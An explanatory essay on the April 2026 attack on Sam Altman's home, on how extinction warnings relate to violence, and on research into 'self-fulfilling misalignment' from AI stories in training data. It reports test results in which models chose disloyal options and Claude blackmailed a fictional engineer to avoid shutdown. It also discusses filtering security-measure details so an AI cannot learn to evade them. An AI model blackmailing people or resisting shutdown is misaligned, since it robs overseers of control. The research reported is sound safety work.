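At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he struck the glass doors there with a chair and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside.

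Of all the alleged attacks on the AI industry, the one on Sam Altman's home has the clearest link to fear of extinction. Prosecutors say that the defendant, Moreno-Gama, carried a document called "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), his writings warned of "impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

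His lawyer attributes the events to a mental health crisis. In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Illness and ideas can both contribute to an attack, because someone with psychosis may build a delusion from whatever frightening ideas they have encountered.

Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that months before the attack the suspect told podcast producers he had considered killing technology executives. He then said in a recorded interview that it was "not practical". He had briefly taken part in groups that want limits on advanced AI and say they oppose violence. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were looking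 for a woman who had telephoned his hotel and might have helped him.

There is little evidence for the second attack that many accounts say took place two days later. Police arrested two people after a shot was fired from a car near Altman's home, and The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reports that officers booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. According to Gizchina, OpenAI said there was no indication that anyone had targeted the house. In Indianapolis that same week, someone fired 13 shots into the home of a councilman who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The note was about a building project, and nothing connects it to fears of extinction.

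One case gives only a rough idea of how often extinction warnings lead to violence. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of American adults, or about 114 million people, were concerned about AI ending the human race. Even if such fears caused the April attack, they led only about one in 100 million worried people to violence. At that rate, a message that reaches a whole country could still lead someone to attack.

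Altman responded by asking people to tone down their rhetoric about AI. Those who warn about AI reply that they want laws and treaties, and that killing an executive would not stop a company or its rivals. The reply is sound, but warnings can still be misread. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban. He meant action by states under a treaty, but some readers took it as a call to violence. Campaigners can make such misreadings less likely by ruling out violence in the warning itself, and they can give frightened people a lawful way to act.

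### What AI systems learn from stories about AI

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the company then trains it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that a model pretrained on thousands of stories about treacherous machines may predict that an AI will be treacherous and, when told that it is an AI, act that way. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions.

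The mechanism is plausible because models do apply what they have read about themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When told that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop the hypothesis, still called it "pretty hypothetical". Dario Amodei takes the hypothesis seriously. The forum post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* quotes him on the many science-fiction stories of AI rebellion that models read, and on "doomerism" as a self-fulfilling belief.

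In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained versions of a fairly small model on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and changed only the material about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the pretraining text to remove most discussion of AI, including evil machines such as HAL 9000. For two more, they added invented documents about AIs in dangerous situations to the ordinary text, amounting to about 1% of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

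The researchers then gave each model thousands of short dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
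|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows support the hypothesis, because reading what people normally write about AI made the models choose badly more often. Extra stories of bad AI made little further difference, and none on the second set. Good examples had by far the largest effect, even on the second set.

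These differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early can make it easier to train away, though some versions given those stories only late in training stayed worse.

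A model that picks the right answer in a quiz might still misbehave when it has real tasks and tools. The models Tice and colleagues trained were also far less capable than today's leading systems, and the team had the budget to train each version only once. Adding good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

Anthropic has tried something similar on its own, much more capable models. In an earlier test, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that post-training had not covered such situations, and that the model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories do. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the test was not named Claude.

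They therefore trained models on stories of AIs acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The best version reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents persisted through later training.

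The fall to 19% is the combined effect of the stories and the other documents, so it does not measure the effect of the stories alone. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure which features of the stories matter. Other methods worked better on the same kind of test. For example, training Claude to give people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour close to zero with far less text.

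### Whether to stay silent

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027* could help cause the disaster it described. The project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Both sets of experiments weaken that reply, because pretraining text still affected models after post-training, especially in situations that post-training had not covered.

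Their practical argument holds up better. One more story, they wrote, is a drop in the ocean. Tice and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Removing 46.5 billion tokens, mostly about AI, lowered bad choices on the first set of questions by 14 percentage points. A novel has about 130,000 tokens, so if every token mattered equally, its share would be

130,000 / 46,500,000,000 × 14 ≈ 0.00004 points

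Even 10,000 retellings of the same length would add only about 0.4 points. The real effect may not be proportional, and a model might identify more with a story that names it or closely matches its circumstances. Still, a novelist who chose not to write such a story would change almost nothing, because *The Terminator* and its many imitators are already online.

AI companies can do much more, by filtering their training data or, more effectively, by adding examples of good behaviour. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding such examples only in the last 1% of base training, so a company could use this method on a model it has already largely trained. Many of the helpful examples showed an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it, so training on text about the danger helped the models. The public can therefore go on discussing AI catastrophe if companies do this work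 and test whether it has succeeded.

That condition may become harder to meet. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's concern that the problem could get far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because the stories about such AIs in their training data are much darker. Nobody can yet test the remedy on a superhuman model.

The case for secrecy is stronger for technical details than for novels. Transformer quotes Alek Westover, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who wants companies to filter discussions of their security measures out of training data so that a misbehaving AI would have to work out for itself how to evade them. The public would lose very little if researchers published the general result of a safety test but kept the exact method out of the data.
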